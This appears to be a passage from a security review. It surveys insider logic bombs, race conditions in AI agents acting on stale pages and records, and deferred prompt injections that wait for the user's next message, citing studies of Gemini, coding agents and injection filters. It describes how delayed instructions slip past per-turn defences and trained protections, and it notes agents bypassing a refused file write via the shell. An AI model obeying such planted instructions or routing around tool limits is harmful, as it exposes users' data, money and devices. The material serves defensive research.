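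It would help much less against logic bombs, because insiders usually plant them while they still have legitimate access. Of the fifteen insiders in CERT's programming cases, only two got into systems after their employment ended. Duronio, Das and Lu all planted their code before they left. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) describes an administrator at a defence manufacturer who moved the company's production software onto one server and then intimidated a coworker into handing over the only backup tapes. After the company dismissed him, a bomb he had planted earlier deleted the last copy. The company put the cost at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

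An employer therefore also has to check what the person left behind. Fannie Mae shut off Makwana's access on the night of 24 October, but his script stayed in place for five more days, and its chance discovery suggests that nobody was looking for it. The company had the information for a targeted search, because its logs showed that his account was in use on the development server almost two hours after his dismissal. Investigators later used those logs to trace the script to him. If the script had run, it would have erased logs, including the ones that recorded his visit.

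Searching an entire system for hidden code is expensive. Das had been the lead contractor on a system that handled pay for nearly 200,000 Army reservists, and he planted his code in the days before another company took over the contract. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Georgia Man Sentenced for Compromising U.S. Army Computer Program* puts the Army's labour costs at about $2.6 million, which covered removing the code, restoring the data and reviewing the whole system for anything else he might have left. Few employers would spend that much each time somebody leaves. Checking a departing administrator's recent changes would cost far less, but it could miss code as old as the bomb at Deutsche Morgan Grenfell.

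In Lu's case, the damage began when his employer disabled his account, a step that security advisers recommend. He had lost responsibilities and system access in a 2018 reorganization, and by August 2019 he had written code that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account. The company did so on 9 September, and the code locked out thousands of users around the world. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* says that the company had placed him on leave, while *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, from the department's Ohio office, says that it had terminated him.

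Lu's case supports reviewing changes while people are still employed, since his code was in place for at least five weeks before anyone disabled his account. It is only a weak argument for leaving accounts open. An employer that waits gives an angry administrator continued access, as Makwana had for an afternoon, and Lu himself deleted encrypted data on the day he had to return his laptop.

### What the record leaves out

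Some well-known stories about logic bombs are disputed. In 2023 the hacker group Dragon Sector and an independent repair firm alleged that the Polish manufacturer Newag had programmed some of its trains to stop working if other companies repaired them. Newag denied this and said the allegations were part of a campaign by its competitors. Thomas Reed wrote in a 2004 book that the CIA had caused an explosion in a Siberian pipeline in 1982 by hiding a logic bomb in control software that a KGB operative stole from a Canadian company. A KGB veteran denied that the CIA had caused any such explosion, and the story may be a hoax.

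The cases that ended in convictions are more reliable individually, but they are a biased sample. Keeney and colleagues found their cases through news reports, court databases and Secret Service files, and they caution that these may not represent cases that never reached such records. Companies may not report an attack because the damage was small, the evidence was weak or they feared bad publicity. According to figures Cappelli gave in Dark Reading's *The Devils in the Design*, 74% of the enterprises that had experienced an insider attack never reported it to law enforcement.

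Other logic bombs may never have been recognized. For about two years, Siemens mistook Tinley's for ordinary faults, and Lin's first attempt failed without anyone noticing. A bomb that erased the evidence of its own planting could pass for an accident. Routine review probably also catches more logic bombs than the record shows, because a company that rejects a suspicious change before release has no damage to report and little reason to call the police. The prominence of chance discoveries in the known cases is therefore poor evidence that logic bombs are usually found by chance.

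## Files, records and web pages that change before the agent acts

The altered payee record requires only an edit after the assistant has read it, whereas a logic bomb requires someone to hide code in advance. Researchers began testing agents for this kind of race condition in 2025, and had to decide which changes should count.

### When a change becomes a flaw

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define the flaw for agents that operate a web browser. The agent captures a view of the page at the check time, and the browser carries out the agent's chosen action at the use time. The window runs from the check time up to the use time. In slightly simplified notation, a flaw exists when

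*s*₁ ≠ *s*₂ and Bind(*a*, *s*₁) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*₂)

- *s*₁ is the state of the page at the check time.
- *s*₂ is the state of the page at the use time.
- *a* is the action the agent chose, such as clicking a button.
- Bind(*a*, *s*) is the actual element or value that *a* refers to when the page is in state *s*.

In words, the page has changed during the window, and the same action now refers to something else.

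Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a plane ticket if it costs $600 or less. The page shows $500, so the agent decides to click "Buy", and Bind(*a*, *s*₁) is a purchase at $500. While the model is working out its next step, the price rises to $700. The button hasn't moved and the agent sends the click it had planned, but Bind(*a*, *s*₂) is a purchase at $700, which breaks the user's limit even though the agent checked it correctly.

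The example works only if Bind includes the price. If Bind returned only the button, its output would be the same both times and the condition would not detect the flaw. The requirement that *s*₁ and *s*₂ differ is redundant, because an action can't refer to two different things in the same state, but it makes clear that a change to the page is not enough to meet the condition. A new advertisement at the foot of the page changes the state but does not change the purchase.

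A change can also meet the whole condition and do no harm. If the ticket rose to $550, the click would refer to a new price that the user would still accept. The formula has no term for the user's limit. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) adds one in the form of a safety predicate, a statement about the current state that must be true for the action to be acceptable. Here it would be "the price is at most $600", which is still true at $550 but not at $700.

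One example is a data snapshot that an agent has read as validated and is about to promote. A routine audit entry and a failed validation both give the snapshot a new version number, but only the failed validation means the agent should not promote it. Software that checks only for a new version number can't tell these cases apart.

### How long the window stays open

On the Linux machine that Borisov and colleagues timed, the unsafe pair of file calls took 3 microseconds. Agents that work from screenshots take seconds to act on what they see. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the time between screenshot and action for a desktop agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. Over ten tasks, the gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. Jiang and colleagues put a typical reasoning step at 5 to 15 seconds. Both figures are well above the 1.70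 seconds that Lilienthal and Hong measured between two tool calls in Slack, though that agent ran on an older model and didn't have to interpret screenshots.

Several seconds is ample time for someone who controls the page to change it. Ordinary pages also change within that time. Jiang and colleagues show the Forbes homepage loading an advertisement over part of the page shortly after the page first appears, so a click meant for an article can open the advertiser's site.

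A kernel can check a file and open it in one step because it controls both operations. Nobody has the same control over both a model and a third party's website. Jiang and colleagues point out that a browser handles an agent's clicks and keystrokes like any other input, and gives the agent no standard way to pause the page while it decides what to do. Scripts and timers keep running, and network responses keep arriving.

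The chance of a change falling inside the window also depends on how often the record is edited. Zheng and colleagues ran simulated agents against a database while between 1 and 16 other programs edited the same records, each making 20 changes a second. The agents paused for at most 0.3 seconds. Depending on the settings, a change landed in the window in 0% to 79% of attempts. A small company's supplier register might change only a few times a week, so an accidental clash would be rare even with a window of an hour, but an attacker who can edit the register can time a change to fall inside the window.

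### Possible flaws in office tasks

Lilienthal and Hong built TOCTOU-Bench, the first set of test tasks for this problem. They started from AgentDojo, which other researchers had created to study prompt injection. AgentDojo simulates a bank, a Slack workspace, a travel service and an office that includes an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive. Each task pairs a user's instruction with the correct sequence of tool calls.

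Lilienthal and Hong started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo. They removed those designed for prompt injection, which they were not studying, and those with fewer than two tool calls, because this flaw needs a check and a later action that relies on it. They reviewed the remaining 66 by hand and labelled a task vulnerable if an early call read the state of something, a later call depended on that state staying the same, and it could change in between. They labelled 56 of the 66 tasks (85%) vulnerable.

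That figure counts tasks in which a flaw is possible. Nobody altered a record to produce it, and the labels don't measure how likely a change is or how much damage it would do. Paying the printing firm's invoice would count, and so presumably would checking a colleague's calendar and booking a free hour. The share is high mostly because people use assistants to look something up and then act on it.

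Lilienthal and Hong also report that 12% of executed trajectories (the sequences of calls the agent made when it ran) contained a vulnerability, falling to 8% with their three defences in place. This much lower figure isn't an attack success rate either, and it doesn't mean that most of the 56 tasks were safe in practice. When the researchers hand-labelled the plans their GPT-4o agent produced for the 66 tasks, they judged 55 vulnerable, almost the same number as before.

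The gap most likely comes from how vulnerable sequences were counted. The final test used an automatic detector to find them, and in an earlier test that detector had caught only 14% of the vulnerable sequences the agent planned. Fourteen percent of 55 is about eight, and eight is 12% of 66. If the 12% did come from the detector, it includes only the sequences the detector caught, and the real share of runs with a possible flaw would be closer to five in six.

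### Ten browser agents on changing pages

Jiang and colleagues changed pages while agents were using them. Their benchmark, DynWeb, assumes an attacker who controls a website the agent visits but has no access to the agent, its model or the browser. The attacker plants no instructions for the model to read, and the site must keep working normally for human visitors. Nine test cases use pages the researchers built, which change on a fixed schedule. Five more use live websites, to see whether the same failures occur on pages that weren't built for the test. Each case has a simple instruction and a clear test of whether the agent carried it out correctly.

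They ran ten open-source agents from GitHub on all fourteen cases:

| What changes | Constructed cases | Live sites | Agents that failed every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Subscription pop-up; rotating advertisement; advertisement that loads late | eBay and Amazon promotions | 7 of 10 |
| Data | Ticket price; share price; remaining stock; auction bid | Yahoo Finance; CoinMarketCap; Google Sheets | 10 of 10 |
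| Expiry | One-time password; CAPTCHA puzzle with a time limit | None | 10 of 10 |

Seven agents failed all fourteen cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, got through all five layout cases and failed the remaining nine.

In the agents that failed the layout cases, the model picks a point on the screen and the software clicks there. If an advertisement loads late and pushes the intended item down the page, the click lands on the advertisement. Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use instead select an element from the page's underlying structure, such as a link or button. The click follows the element if it moves, and if the element disappears, the action usually fails without clicking anything else.

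Midscene, another of the ten, is evidence against the idea that the three did better because they could read the page's structure and didn't depend on a screenshot. It also takes in structured information about the page, but it acts by clicking coordinates, and it failed every layout case.

A reference to a page element, like a Unix file descriptor, keeps identifying the same object but doesn't guarantee that the data associated with it is unchanged. A reference to the "Buy" button still works after the layout changes, even if the price beside the button has changed too. In the ticket case, both designs click the correct button and buy at $700. The constructed ticket page also omitted the new price from the screen that followed the click, so an agent that looked again then would not have seen it.

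In the expiry cases, an agent reads a one-time password, takes too long to decide what to do with it, and submits it after it has expired. The site rejects the password and issues another, which may expire in the same way, so the task may never finish. This is usually less serious than an unwanted purchase. These cases fit the formal condition only loosely, because the agent enters the same password in the same box and only the password's validity has changed.

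DynWeb shows that these agents can fail in each of the three ways, but it is weaker evidence of how often they would. The researchers timed the changes on their own pages to happen while an agent was planning, and the results record only whether each case produced a failure. They also scored whether the agent acted on the wrong target or relied on an old value, but did not try to estimate the resulting harm.

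The live cases also call for some caution, because two of them ask the agent to report the current price of Apple shares or Bitcoin. These prices change every few seconds, and an agent fails if the page shows a new price before it answers. A person reading the price aloud could fail the same test. The eBay and Amazon promotions are better evidence, because the coordinate-clicking agents opened a different promotion from the one they were told to open.

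### Newer models and records that change silently

In DynWeb, the page changes between the agent's last look at it and its next click, whereas the payee record changes while the assistant is working on something else. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested the second situation with more recent models. An agent reads a value in a simulated workplace application and moves on to another step, and the value then changes without any notification. The original page stays available, so the agent could check it again.

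Before running any agent, Kadu and colleagues checked that each change happened when it should, that the task was still possible afterwards and that the scoring worked. Without such checks, a flaw in the test can look like a failure by the agent. For instance, if a value changes before the agent first sees it, the agent never held an outdated value.

In one task, the agent had to book a clinic appointment that fitted the user's email and calendar. After the agent had seen where a session would take place, the clinic moved it. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 attempts when the confirmation page contained nothing extra, in 2 of 16 when that page included a reminder to check the original page and a link to it, and in 15 of 16 when it displayed the current location. The model could evidently use the new location when it saw it, but it rarely checked for a change, even when given a link.

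The other task was to approve an insurance claim. The correct amount was the claim minus the deductible, up to the policy's current limit, and the limit changed after the agent had read it. Opus 5 reread the policy without prompting and approved the right amount in all ten attempts. Claude Sonnet 5, another model from the same company, approved the right amount in 1 of 10 attempts, and in 9 of 10 when the approval page displayed the current policy. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests in the paper, Sonnet's improvement was no longer statistically significant, but the difference between the displayed location and the reminder in the clinic task still was.

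The samples are small and come from a single simulated workplace, and the two tasks differ in too many ways for the results to rank the models. Still, with no help in either task, Opus 5 succeeded every time in the policy task, where it rechecked the record, and failed every time in the clinic task, where it didn't. It isn't clear why it rechecked one and not the other. A model's good score on one kind of record is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat another.

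A harness also cannot rely on the model to express doubt when its information is out of date. Zheng and colleagues asked small open models to propose database changes and state their confidence. Without any safeguard, models that never declined to act made an unsafe change in 41.7% of decisions, though this rate depends on the mix of cases the researchers constructed. Stated confidence distinguished safe proposals from unsafe ones about as well as chance, and 87% of proposals fell in the highest of ten confidence bands. This is unsurprising, since the models could not see that the record had changed.

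### Files that somebody else is editing

Coding agents face the same problem when a person or a second agent edits a file that the first agent has already read. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked in widely used agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. They judged 65 to be missing, including transactions, the remedy that Porter and colleagues built into Linux.

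A developer could instead make the file tool refuse to write when the file has changed since the agent read it, but this would cover only writes made through that tool. In experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, Li and colleagues found that an agent can still use the shell to make a write that the file tool has refused.

An agent can do damage without writing anything if it bases its answer on something it read that has since changed. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) tests this with 40 question-answering tasks. In each, the agent reads a file containing a false name, date or number, and the software then restores the correct version. The agent has to notice that what it read earlier no longer matches the file. It can search and read files but not run shell commands, so that the test measures whether it keeps relying on the old text.

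### A race inside OpenClaw's sandbox

In all of these tests, the model's processing time creates or lengthens the window. The harness can also contain an older kind of race that doesn't involve the model. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, can use a sandbox called OpenShell to restrict its file writes to one part of the disk. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's entry *CVE-2026-44112* (2026), OpenClaw versions before 2026.4.22 had a TOCTOU flaw in these writes. An attacker who swapped a link at the right moment could redirect a write outside the permitted area.

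This is essentially the flaw that Bishop and Dilger described in 1996. The sandbox software does both the checking and the writing, so a faster or more careful model would not have helped.

The security firm VulnCheck first scored the flaw's severity at 6.0 out of 10, or medium, assuming that an attack would be difficult and need particular conditions. By 13 May, a week after the entry appeared, its record *OpenClaw < 2026.4.22* (2026) listed an attack as easy and the score as 8.4, or 9.6 under an older version of the scoring system. The same record includes a 7 May assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which lists no known exploitation.

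OpenClaw's developers had dealt with a similar flaw only weeks before. An advisory from 13 March, GitLab's *GHSA-mj4p-rc52-m843* (2026), describes a sandbox that checked the final destination of a write but did not make sure that the temporary file it created along the way was in a folder it had verified. On the same day as the May entry, the database also published *CVE-2026-44113* (2026), another TOCTOU flaw in the same part of the sandbox, so fixing one pair of calls evidently left others vulnerable.

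### How much research there is

Rashidi's July 2026 survey of coding-agent security put only two of its 39 papers in the TOCTOU category, one by Lilienthal and Hong and one by Jiang and colleagues. It counted six papers on access control and five on isolating agents from the rest of the machine.

The true number was higher even then. Rashidi acknowledges that the search was not exhaustive, and the count leaves out Xu's desktop study, which had appeared in April. The search terms included "sandbox", "access control" and "TOCTOU", but researchers with a database background tend to call the problem concurrency control or transactions. Zheng and colleagues cite at least four such papers from the first half of 2026. Their own paper and those on EnvOS, stale files and agents as operating systems all date from September or October, so the subject has grown quickly since the survey.

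Rashidi also argues that the category is too narrow. When an agent connects to an outside service through MCP, it typically reads each tool's description once and trusts it on every later call, although the service could change what the tool does between calls. The same problem arises when a payee record changes after the assistant has read it. Rashidi found four papers on threats to MCP, but no citations in either direction between them and the two papers on TOCTOU.

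## Planted instructions that wait for the user's next message

An attacker can also exploit the time between a check and an action without altering any record. A deferred instruction is a prompt injection that tells the agent to act only once a later condition, called the trigger, is met. The hidden text in the invoice was one example, and its trigger was the bookkeeper's next message.

### A protection that covered one turn

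Johann Rehberger, the researcher who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, found this gap in November 2023 while testing Google's assistant, then called Bard. He published his account in 2024, after Google had renamed the assistant Gemini. The assistant had tools called Extensions. When Rehberger gave it hostile content to analyse, the content could trigger the extensions for flights, hotels and YouTube, several at once. It could not trigger the Workspace extension, which reads the user's email and documents. He inferred that Google had foreseen the threat and prevented untrusted content from triggering this extension in the same turn that the content arrived.

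Rehberger then tried an email with hidden instructions for Gemini to follow on the user's next request. Gemini retrieved the email when asked and fetched no other private material in that turn. On the next request, it used the Workspace extension to fetch a private document that the user had not asked for. The document stayed in the user's chat because Google had already closed a route by which images in a reply could leak text to an outsider. Rehberger warned that the impact would be high if another leak turned up or if Google added an extension that could write or post. Google told him it was tracking the issue.

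The protection failed because it lasted only one turn, while the email stayed in the prompt for the rest of the conversation. In the second turn, the newest text came from the user, so no new untrusted content triggered the rule. But the prompt still contained the attacker's instruction about what to do when the user wrote again. A tool call made at that point directly follows a genuine user message and looks like a response to it.

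Rehberger used the same technique on a newer feature that let Gemini save facts about a user for later sessions. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, from February 2025, describes a document that he uploaded and asked Gemini to summarize. Gemini's summary included the planted instruction. After he sent an ordinary reply, Gemini saved several false details about him, including that he was 102 years old.

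Google rated the risk as low in both likelihood and impact, and that view had some merit. The user had to open a hostile document and then continue the conversation, the planted text was visible in the summary, and Gemini displayed a notice with a link whenever it saved a memory. Rehberger called the attack partly social engineering. But he replied that the effect on an individual could still be significant, since false memories could influence later answers, and that planted text would become harder to spot as responses grew longer.

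He recommended requiring the user's confirmation for every sensitive tool call once untrusted content has entered a conversation. This would close the gap because the rule would apply for as long as the content remains there. But an assistant that handles email reads untrusted content in almost every task, so its user would have to confirm nearly every sensitive action.

### Calendar invitations

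Google's rating became harder to defend later that year. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, described 14 attack scenarios against Gemini's web app, its mobile app and Google Assistant. The attacker hid text in the title of a calendar invitation, the subject line of an email or the name of a shared file, and needed only the victim's email address and a way to share one of these. In many demonstrations, the user asked about upcoming events, received an answer and made a routine reply, and the assistant then acted on the attacker's instruction. It switched on a boiler, opened a window, started a Zoom video call and opened a web page that gave away the phone's rough location. The researchers ran every demonstration on their own accounts and devices.

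Gemini's design already separated the parts that handled different services. A central model, the orchestrator, planned the work and called specialized agents for the calendar, email or smart-home devices. Each agent kept its context private, and only the orchestrator could start another agent. But the calendar agent had to report what it found, and its report included the invitation's title, so the attacker's text reached the one component that could start the smart-home agent.

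Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats as high to critical, although their itemized list puts ten of the 14 (71%) in that range. Three of the 14 rest on argument or earlier work. They cite Rehberger's memory attack for the disinformation scenario, and they present phishing as another use of their spamming technique and a self-spreading email attack as an extension of their data theft, without running either. Their likelihood score averages six factors, such as the equipment and expertise an attacker needs and how much the user has to do, but it doesn't include how often the assistant obeys. The study therefore shows that these attacks were possible and took few resources to attempt on a widely used product, but it doesn't give a success rate.

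Nassi, Cohen and Yair reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. In its full statement, which they published on the study's website, Google called the scenarios "theoretical" but described an accelerated effort to fix them. Google added confirmations for sensitive operations, stricter handling of suspicious links and classifiers that filter out malicious instructions. It said it had rerun the researchers' prompts, and many variations of them, to verify these defences.

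### 896 matched pairs

In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), Szczepaniak, Feldman and two colleagues, one of them Nassi, measured how often models obey such instructions. They wrote 896 pairs of injections. Both injections in a pair had the same malicious goal, the same document and the same agent tools, but one told the agent to act at once and the other told it to wait for a trigger.

Each trial had two turns. In the first, the agent did a harmless task, such as summarizing email, which brought the document into its prompt. In the second, the user sent a harmless message that satisfied the trigger. The immediate version received the same second message, so both versions had two opportunities. An attack succeeded if the agent made the tool call needed for the attack's goal and the software carried it out. The tools came from AgentDojo, the set of simulated services that Lilienthal and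 Hong also used, so a successful transfer changed only a simulated account.

The table shows the share of trials in which each model carried out the attacker's goal. The last two columns show when the conditional version took effect. They can add up to more than the total because in some runs the model acted in both turns.

| Model | Immediate | Conditional | Conditional, first turn | Conditional, second turn |
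|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 (non-reasoning) | 0.0% | 34.2% | 0.3% | 33.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.1% | 26.1% | 0.0% | 26.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 3.0% | 19.4% | 2.6% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 18.6% | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 13.1% | 0.2% | 12.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Mean | 2.4% | 16.5% | | |

The immediate instructions also had a second turn in which to take effect, but they never did so on any model, so the extra turn can't explain the higher success rate of conditional instructions. For most of the models, nearly all the conditional successes came after the trigger.

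The exception, Llama-3.1-8B, often acted on a conditional instruction in the first turn, before the trigger. It waited until the second turn to act in only 8.4% of trials, fewer than the 13.4% in which it obeyed an immediate instruction. If the mean included only trials in which the model waited for the trigger, it would fall from 16.5% to about 14.6%.

Szczepaniak and colleagues conclude that deferral helps an attacker most against capable, well-defended models, which refuse an immediate instruction but follow a conditional one with the same goal. Grok-4.20, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1 behaved this way. The two Qwen models refused the immediate instructions just as reliably, but also refused almost all the conditional ones, often identifying the text as phishing. A model's resistance to immediate injection therefore doesn't predict its resistance to deferred instructions.

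The researchers suggest that a conditional instruction succeeds because it appears to add to the user's request, whereas an immediate one overrides it. The experiment shows when the tool calls happened, but it doesn't separate this cause from other possible ones.

Results also depended on the goal. Financial fraud, the goal closest to the invoice example, required the agent to send money or change a scheduled payment. Conditional instructions achieved this in 42% of trials with Llama-3.1-70B, 38% with Gemini-2.5-flash, 36% with Grok-4.20, 25% with GPT-4.1 and 10% with Llama-3.1-8B. They never succeeded with either Qwen model. Each figure comes from about 100 trials.

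The researchers supplied the trigger every time, so these rates apply only when the trigger occurs. Outside a laboratory, the attacker has to guess what the user will write. That may be easy, since the most effective triggers were routine remarks that people use to end a conversation. With Grok-4.20, these worked in 59.6% of trials, compared with 19.3% for triggers tied to a task request. The researchers also discuss, but did not test, triggers that depend on the user's identity, the work under way or the date.

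The rates apply only to the model versions listed in the table. The researchers queried the three commercial models between 17 and 21 August 2026 and ran the four open models, all from 2024, in compressed form. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, had each released newer models by then. The rates differ by a factor of sixteen across the tested models, so they are not a sound basis for estimating the rates of other models.

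### Nine products with their own defences

A commercial agent has permission rules, filters and standing instructions around its model, and these might stop an attack that the bare model would not. Szczepaniak and colleagues therefore tested nine products in August 2026, with 30 immediate and 30 conditional attacks on each. For the eight coding agents, they put the attack text in a file in a code repository they controlled. The user asked the agent to download and read the repository, then sent a harmless follow-up. They counted an attack as successful if planted test data reached their server. For Google Assistant, the attacks' goals included controlling devices, deleting calendar events and streaming video of the user.

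| Product | Model or setting | Immediate | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 3% | 83% |
| GitHub Copilot | MAI Code-1-Flash, low | 0% | 70% |
| Devin CLI | Cascade SWE 1.6 | 0% | 57% |
| Amazon Kiro CLI | qwen3-coder-next | 0% | 57% |
| Cursor CLI | Composer 2.5 Fast | 0% | 53% |
| Qwen Code | qwen3-coder-next | 0% | 53% |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 50% |
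| Google Assistant | Not stated | 0% | 50% |
| OpenAI Codex | 5.4-mini, low reasoning | 0% | 43% |

With 30 trials, each percentage is a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 27% to 61% for Codex and from about 66% to 93% for Gemini CLI, and a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%. The order of the products in the table therefore means little, but the gap between immediate and conditional attacks is clear even with the widest of these intervals.

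Several of the products ran on small or fast models, and two used a low setting, so the results may not hold when the same products use their makers' strongest models. The researchers also compared the conditional attacks with only one style of immediate attack, and they acknowledge that a better one might have narrowed the gap. The models, tasks and definitions of success all differed from those in the tests of bare models, so the higher rates here don't show that products are weaker.

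The goals of the Google Assistant attacks match scenarios from the calendar study, and half the attempts worked more than a year after Google had described its new defences. Thirty trials can't show why, but they suggest that the defences left gaps. When the paper appeared, its authors were still notifying the companies, and they withheld their data and attack details until the companies had time to respond.

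### Newer models and longer conversations

*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models on a separate benchmark in which another model imitates the tools. One part compares 162 planted instructions meant to take effect immediately with versions that stay in the conversation until the user's next request. The average success rate across seven models was 8.8% for the immediate versions and 27.0% for the delayed ones. The rate rose from 17.9% to 74.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 3.1% to 42.0% for Llama-3.3-70B, but only from 6.2% to 9.3% for Gemini-3.1-Pro.

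With GPT-5.4, the attack success rate instead fell from 3.7% for immediate instructions to 0.0% for deferred ones. Waiting can therefore make an attack less likely to work, at least with this model and this set of instructions. GPT-5.4's rate was also zero on a variant in which the agent first had to ask the user for a missing detail and then use the answer against them. The average for that variant was 25.7%, compared with 0.5% for the immediate version. These results support the finding that deferral often helps the attacker, but rates vary widely across models and tests, which is further reason to doubt any single rate.

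Both studies mostly used two-turn conversations, so they don't show how long a deferred instruction remains effective. A longer conversation might push the instruction out of the prompt, or the harness might drop it when summarizing older messages. The nearest evidence concerns planted false facts, such as a wrong account identifier that the agent later relies on. When Li and colleagues delayed the request that used the false fact until the twentieth interaction, success fell from 62.7% to 40.7%. If instructions fade at a similar rate, many would still work after an afternoon of use, but none of these studies measured that.

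### Why training against injection missed the later turn

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions that arrive in data. *SecAlign* (2024) introduced a method that trains a model to prefer one of two responses to the same prompt. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) explains how a later version works. The method takes an instruction that comes with some data and inserts a second, unrelated instruction at a random position in the data. The original model answers each instruction separately. Training then makes the answer to the user's instruction more likely and the answer to the inserted one less likely.

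Szczepaniak and colleagues tested the released Meta-SecAlign-70B on 2,002 pairs of attacks and compared it with Llama-3.3-70B, the model it is based on:

| Model | Immediate | Conditional, first turn | Conditional, second turn | Conditional, either turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7% | 12.0% | 17.1% | 27.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.8% | 11.8% |

The training stopped every immediate attack and more than half of the conditional ones. The remaining attacks all took effect in the second turn. The researchers explain that by then the instruction had moved from the part of the prompt reserved for untrusted data into the conversation history, which the model treats as trusted, and the newest message was a harmless one from the user. During training, the inserted instruction is always in the data and the model responds straight away, so it never practised ignoring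 an instruction from an earlier turn.

Adding the missing examples helped only slightly. The researchers continued the training with 1,200 examples of two-turn attacks, in which the preferred response was to leave the planted instruction alone. The attack success rate fell from 11.8% to 9.6% at the best of three checkpoints, then rose slightly as training went on. This was a brief attempt, and more varied examples might do better, but it suggests that training on the right kind of attack isn't enough by itself. *SecAlign* had already cautioned that the method was not a standalone solution to prompt injection.

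### Screening text on arrival

A deferred instruction is inactive in the first turn, but its text is already present, so a filter that scans each email or web page before the model processes it could catch the instruction however long it was meant to wait. Szczepaniak and colleagues tested three existing classifiers: Meta's Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and PIShield. The first two analyse the text directly, while PIShield passes it through a language model and examines the model's internal activity.

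The paper reports detection rates on two test sets. The first is a collection of documents, 1,870 with conditional instructions and 3,998 without. The second consists of tool results recorded while an agent based on Llama-3.3-70B worked in AgentDojo. For both, the researchers set each classifier to flag at most about 1% of harmless text. The table also shows the share of attacks that would still have succeeded against that agent with a filter, compared with 34.3% without one.

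| Classifier | Caught in documents | Caught in tool results | Attacks that still succeed | Same, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 52.7% | 17.6% | 22.7% | 7.5% |
| PIGuard | 40.5% | 1.2% | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| PIShield | 13.4% | 56.6% | 9.7% | 29.2% |

PIShield was the weakest on documents and the strongest on tool results. The documents were fairly short, and many resembled chat messages, while the tool results were longer and full of structured data. Anyone choosing a filter from the document test alone would have picked Prompt Guard 2 and stopped far fewer attacks in tool results. The paper states at one point that the existing classifiers catch at most 18.8% of malicious tool results, which contradicts PIShield's 56.6%.

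Without a defense, attacks succeeded in 34.3% of runs here and 27.5% in the SecAlign test. The rates differ because the researchers left out runs in which the prompt had grown too long for the model. The defenses can therefore be compared fairly only by the percentage reduction each achieved in its own test. SecAlign cut successful attacks by 57%, PIShield by 72% and Prompt Guard 2 by 34%.

None of the three classifiers had been trained on conditional instructions. When the researchers retrained them on examples, Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard improved greatly on tool results. PIShield appears to have got worse, but the researchers retrained it on text cut to 256 tokens and then applied it to much longer text, so they don't consider its 29.2% a fair result.

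Retraining also led the filters to flag many harmless Wikipedia passages. At their default settings, the final versions of Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard flagged 47% and 39% of them. The average over all types of text hid this, because false alarms on the other types stayed low. A company whose agent reads reference material through one of these filters might find much of that material blocked.

### DeFuse and its limits

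The researchers also built their own filter, DeFuse, which looks specifically for conditional instructions. It slides a 15-word window along the text five words at a time, scores each window, and uses the highest score as the document's score. The scoring relies on simple word statistics instead of a large model, so DeFuse takes about 1.2 milliseconds per document, compared with 31 for Prompt Guard 2.

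DeFuse cut the attack success rate from 34.3% to 3.0%, the paper's best result, but with an allowance of 5% false alarms. The retrained Prompt Guard 2 reached 7.5% with an allowance of 1%. At that 1% target, 25.8% of attacks still succeeded against DeFuse. It gives so many harmless tool results a near-maximum attack score that no threshold yields a false-alarm rate close to 1%, and the next stricter setting misses most attacks.

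Whether a 5% false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on how many tool results an agent reads. If false alarms are independent and a task involves 20 tool results, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. At a 1% rate, it would be 18%. The researchers applied the filters to recordings of earlier runs and counted an attack as blocked if the filter flagged any tool result in the run. This is a reasonable way to count blocked attacks, but it doesn't show how many legitimate tasks would have failed.

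Long documents make the problem worse, because every window is another chance for a false alarm. If each window has a probability *p* of a false alarm and a document has *N* windows, the probability for the whole document is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

A 2,000-word document in the researchers' test had 402 windows. With *p* at 1%, the formula gives a 98% chance of flagging it even if it is harmless. To keep that chance at 5%, *p* would have to be about 0.013%. The formula assumes the windows are independent, which they are not, because neighbouring windows share ten words. Still, longer harmless texts were also flagged more often in the measurements. At a fixed default threshold, DeFuse flagged 6% of harmless 20-word texts, 31% of 100-word texts and all the 2,000-word texts. An operator would have to adjust the threshold to the length of each document.

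DeFuse's only examples of harmless text were emails from the energy company Enron. The researchers set a threshold on these emails and tested it on other material. When they cut every document to 100 words, the false-alarm rate stayed between 4% and 9%. At full length, it rose to 46% for Wikipedia articles and 84% for government reports, mainly because of their length. A harder test would use harmless text with the same form as the attacks. Business email is full of conditional requests, such as asking a colleague to call when a delivery arrives, and an assistant that can't read them would be of little use.

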